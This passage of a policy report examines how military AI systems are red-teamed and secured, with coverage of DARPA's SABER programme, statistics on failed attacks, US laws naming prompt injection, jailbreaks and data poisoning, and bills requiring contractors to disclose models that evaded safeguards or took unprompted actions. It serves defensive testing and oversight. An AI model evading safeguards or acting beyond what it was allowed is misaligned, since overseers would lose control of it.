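P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, adjusted to a common scale. The three θ values are weights that add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack A slows the vehicle by 10%, so P is 0.9, but is quick and cheap, with T and C both 0.1. Attack B slows it by 90%, so P is 0.1, but T and C are both 0.9. With equal weights, A scores 2.7 and B scores 1.6. If damage gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each, A scores 1.4 and B scores 3.8. An army worried about a state that has years to prepare should use something like the second set of weights.

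For the drone, Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the performance figure under attack, but dividing that by the normal success rate would make P rise and R fall as the attacks got better. The formula works as intended if P uses the success rate under attack instead.

DARPA wants R to be 20% higher in the third experiment than in the first, and 40% higher in the fourth. These targets measure how much the red team improves, not how safe the vehicle is. The team starts with little or no capability, and some improvement would come just from attacking the same vehicle repeatedly. A second team without the new tools would be a better baseline than the first experiment.

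### Are the risks still largely unknown?

DARPA's *SABER* programme page still stated in January 2026 that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems in operation "remain largely unknown". A month later, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems and repeated the warning.

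The programme runs for 24 months. If it began with the BAE contract, the ground vehicle tests would end around early 2027 and the drone tests late that year. DARPA's statement was therefore probably still true of such vehicles at the end of 2026, as far as the public can tell. Officials may know more, because the exercises require a secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything participants publish.

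More is known about language models, because companies and government institutes attack them in public tests. But most of those tests simulate offices and company networks, so they only roughly show how a model would respond to attacks in a wartime headquarters. SABER will not fill this gap, because DARPA limited it to *discriminative* models, which classify or detect things, and excluded generative ones, such as language models. The assistant in the invented command system would have to be tested under a different programme.

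SABER also leaves out defence. The red team will tell the blue teams what it finds, but others are responsible for making the vehicles harder to attack.

### What fifty failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team attacks a drone 50 times and fails every time. If each attack independently has a probability p of working, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. The testers can therefore rule out a success rate above roughly 6% at 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a rate of 5%.

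An enemy with many tanks could make good use of a 5% success rate. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials:

| Trials, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still consistent with the result |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Field trials are slow, so they produce few runs. If a team managed eight runs a day for seven days, it would have 56, or 14 for each of four levels of attacker knowledge. Even if no attack succeeded, the results would be consistent with an attack success rate of up to 19% at each level. Simulators can provide thousands more runs, but only field trials can show whether the simulator is realistic.

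The runs may not be independent either. If fifty flights past the same tank on one sunny afternoon provided only as much information as ten in varied conditions, they would rule out only attack success rates above about 26%.

The limit also applies only to the attacks that the team tried. Fifty failed attacks with one printed pattern provide almost no evidence about a better pattern, a poisoned training set or a tampered library. An enemy will look for attacks that the testers did not try. Retraining the detector also makes the results out of date.

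A successful attack is more informative than a clean result. If one attempt in 50 works and the testers can repeat it, they know the weakness exists and can show the contractor how to reproduce it. An official should therefore ask which attacks the red team tried, how much it knew about the system and how long it had. A clean result after two days with no access to the model deserves much less trust than one after two months with a full copy.

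### What US law requires

Congress put several AI security duties into the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to create a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and provide for staff training. The secretary also had to report to Congress by 31 August on current practices, gaps and the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software.

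The section lists threats the policy must address, including malicious code in model files, model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model theft through repeated queries, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. It does not mention attacks through a camera or other sensor. The list isn't exhaustive, so the policy can cover sensor attacks, but a programme that addressed only the named threats could leave out attacks like the painted tank.

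According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary must write a security framework that covers insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and then make it binding on contractors through procurement rules. The strictest requirements, for the most capable AI, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The section requires a progress report within 180 days but sets no date for finishing the framework.

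Section 1533 deals with testing most directly. According to WilmerHale, it requires the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 and gives that team until June 2027 to produce a framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. By June 2027, GenAI.mil will have been open for about a year and a half.

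Lawfare suggests that the Pentagon may emphasize safety less when implementing this framework than the law's wording implies. It also says the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree on cybersecurity.

Congress has not finished the next act. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, and the House released its own version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for tools that automatically check how AI systems protect their data, as well as sections on an alternative route for testing weapons and on making existing weapons harder to hack.

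A House subcommittee had proposed broader measures in May, set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a legal summary, describes the programme as the first of its kind but short on detail. Another measure would speed up the approval and deployment of AI models. A third would update the policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions about the use of force, with requirements for testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation". The department would need this rapid retesting if models changed as quickly as the deployment proposal intends.

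### Code written by AI

A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. It encourages the use of AI to write and modernise code but treats the result as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain responsible for the code and must review it for security flaws and subtle errors, then put it through the same tests as code written by hand. A person must approve any change that AI makes to a function critical to security or safety.

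Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. They keep this record with the other evidence about the program, as they would a bill of materials. If researchers later found that a model often produced faulty login checks, the army could search for programs written with its help.

Carefully reviewing AI-generated code takes time. Suppose a developer with an AI tool produces 3,000 lines of code a day, and a reviewer can check 300 lines an hour. Reviewing one day's code would take ten hours, more than one full-time reviewer could do in a day. Teams will be tempted to skim the code or have another model review it, and that model may miss the same kinds of error.

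The instruction also covers AI that becomes part of a system. Before deployment, the responsible organisation must set requirements for the risks of each use and check that performance and fixes are sufficient. It must then keep monitoring performance. This process would catch a detector that misses painted tanks only if the tests include painted tanks.

### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

Tests before deployment can't detect a theft that happens afterwards. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that the bill would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million.

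These companies would have to report security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that it is material. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who can access their weights and training, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate.

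Senator Gillibrand had put the same two deadlines in a bill in June, according to her office. The Small Wars Journal (2026) lists poisoned training data and supply-chain compromises among the incidents the earlier bill covers.

An official with this information could suspend use of a stolen model or warn other units before an enemy had studied it for long. The officials who approve AI systems would also learn about problems that a contractor might prefer not to disclose. But the seven-day deadline starts only when the company decides that a problem is material, and the company could take weeks to decide.

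The $100 million threshold leaves out many suppliers whose failure could do harm. The nine companies that shared $93.6 million for NGC2 applications in October could not reach it through that award, and the firm that labels the drone's pictures would almost certainly be too small. A lower threshold would cover more of the attack surface, but small firms may lack the staff to do the paperwork. Requiring the large contractor to report incidents at its suppliers could be one solution.

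Even 72 hours is slow for some attacks. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen logins within hours. Reports that take 72 hours are more useful for finding out which systems an attacker has touched than for stopping the first theft.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. The Banks–Gillibrand bill is stricter because it combines voluntary guidance with mandatory reports.

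### Britain and NATO

In 2023, the British Ministry of Defence began replacing its approval process, called accreditation, with an approach called Secure by Design. Under it, each programme manages its cyber risks for as long as the system is in use. This suits AI better than a single approval, because a model may change many times. It also gives more responsibility to the people who want the system in service soon. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, adds rules for managing AI risks throughout a system's life.

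NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI within clearly defined uses. A 2024 revision called for testing arrangements that the whole alliance could use. The strategy sets no pass mark, so two allies could connect their command systems after very different tests.

### The price of waiting

People who want AI in the field sooner have a serious argument. A drone that finds ambushes saves lives as soon as it arrives, and troops waiting for it must rely on human lookouts, who get tired and can also be fooled. No test range reproduces a real enemy, so some weaknesses will appear only in use. Software also changes so often that a version may be out of use by the end of a year-long test. Congress accepted part of this argument in Section 1513, which requires the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits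 of new requirements.

The argument for testing a detector before deployment is that every drone using it has the same weaknesses, whereas a tired soldier's mistake is limited to one place. Months of successful use don't show that the system is safe, because an enemy who discovers a weakness may wait until the first day of an offensive to exploit it. By then, units may have given up their older methods, and a corrected model could take weeks to reach every drone.

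Suppose, hypothetically, that the drone saves two lives a month, so delaying it for a six-month test would result in 12 deaths. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the detector has a flaw that an enemy will find and use, resulting in 100 deaths, and that the test would find 60% of such flaws. Testing would then save six lives on average (0.1 × 0.6 × 100), half as many as would be lost to the delay. If the whole army relied on the detector and the flaw would result in 1,000 deaths, testing would save 60 lives on average, more than would be lost to the delay.

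A short test would prevent more deaths than it caused in both cases. If one month of testing found 40% of the flaws, it would lead to two deaths and prevent four in the first case and 40 in the second. The other five months would lead to ten more deaths and prevent another two or 20. An army could therefore test the drone for a month, give it to a few units that keep their older methods, and keep attacking it on the test range while those units use it. It should finish the longer test before every unit depends on the drone.

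The right amount of testing also depends on how easily people can undo a mistake. A system that picks targets needs more testing than one that summarizes supplies, because an officer can correct a wrong summary the next morning but can't reverse a strike on the wrong vehicle. Senator Gillibrand's June bill makes a similar distinction. According to her office, it would require written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for "high-consequence" AI, including systems for lethal targeting, cyber operations and nuclear command. The Small Wars Journal called the bill laudable but saw a tension between such safeguards and operational demand.

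A senior official would also need test results to base the decision on. In March 2025, Bastian found that the Pentagon had no test ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them.
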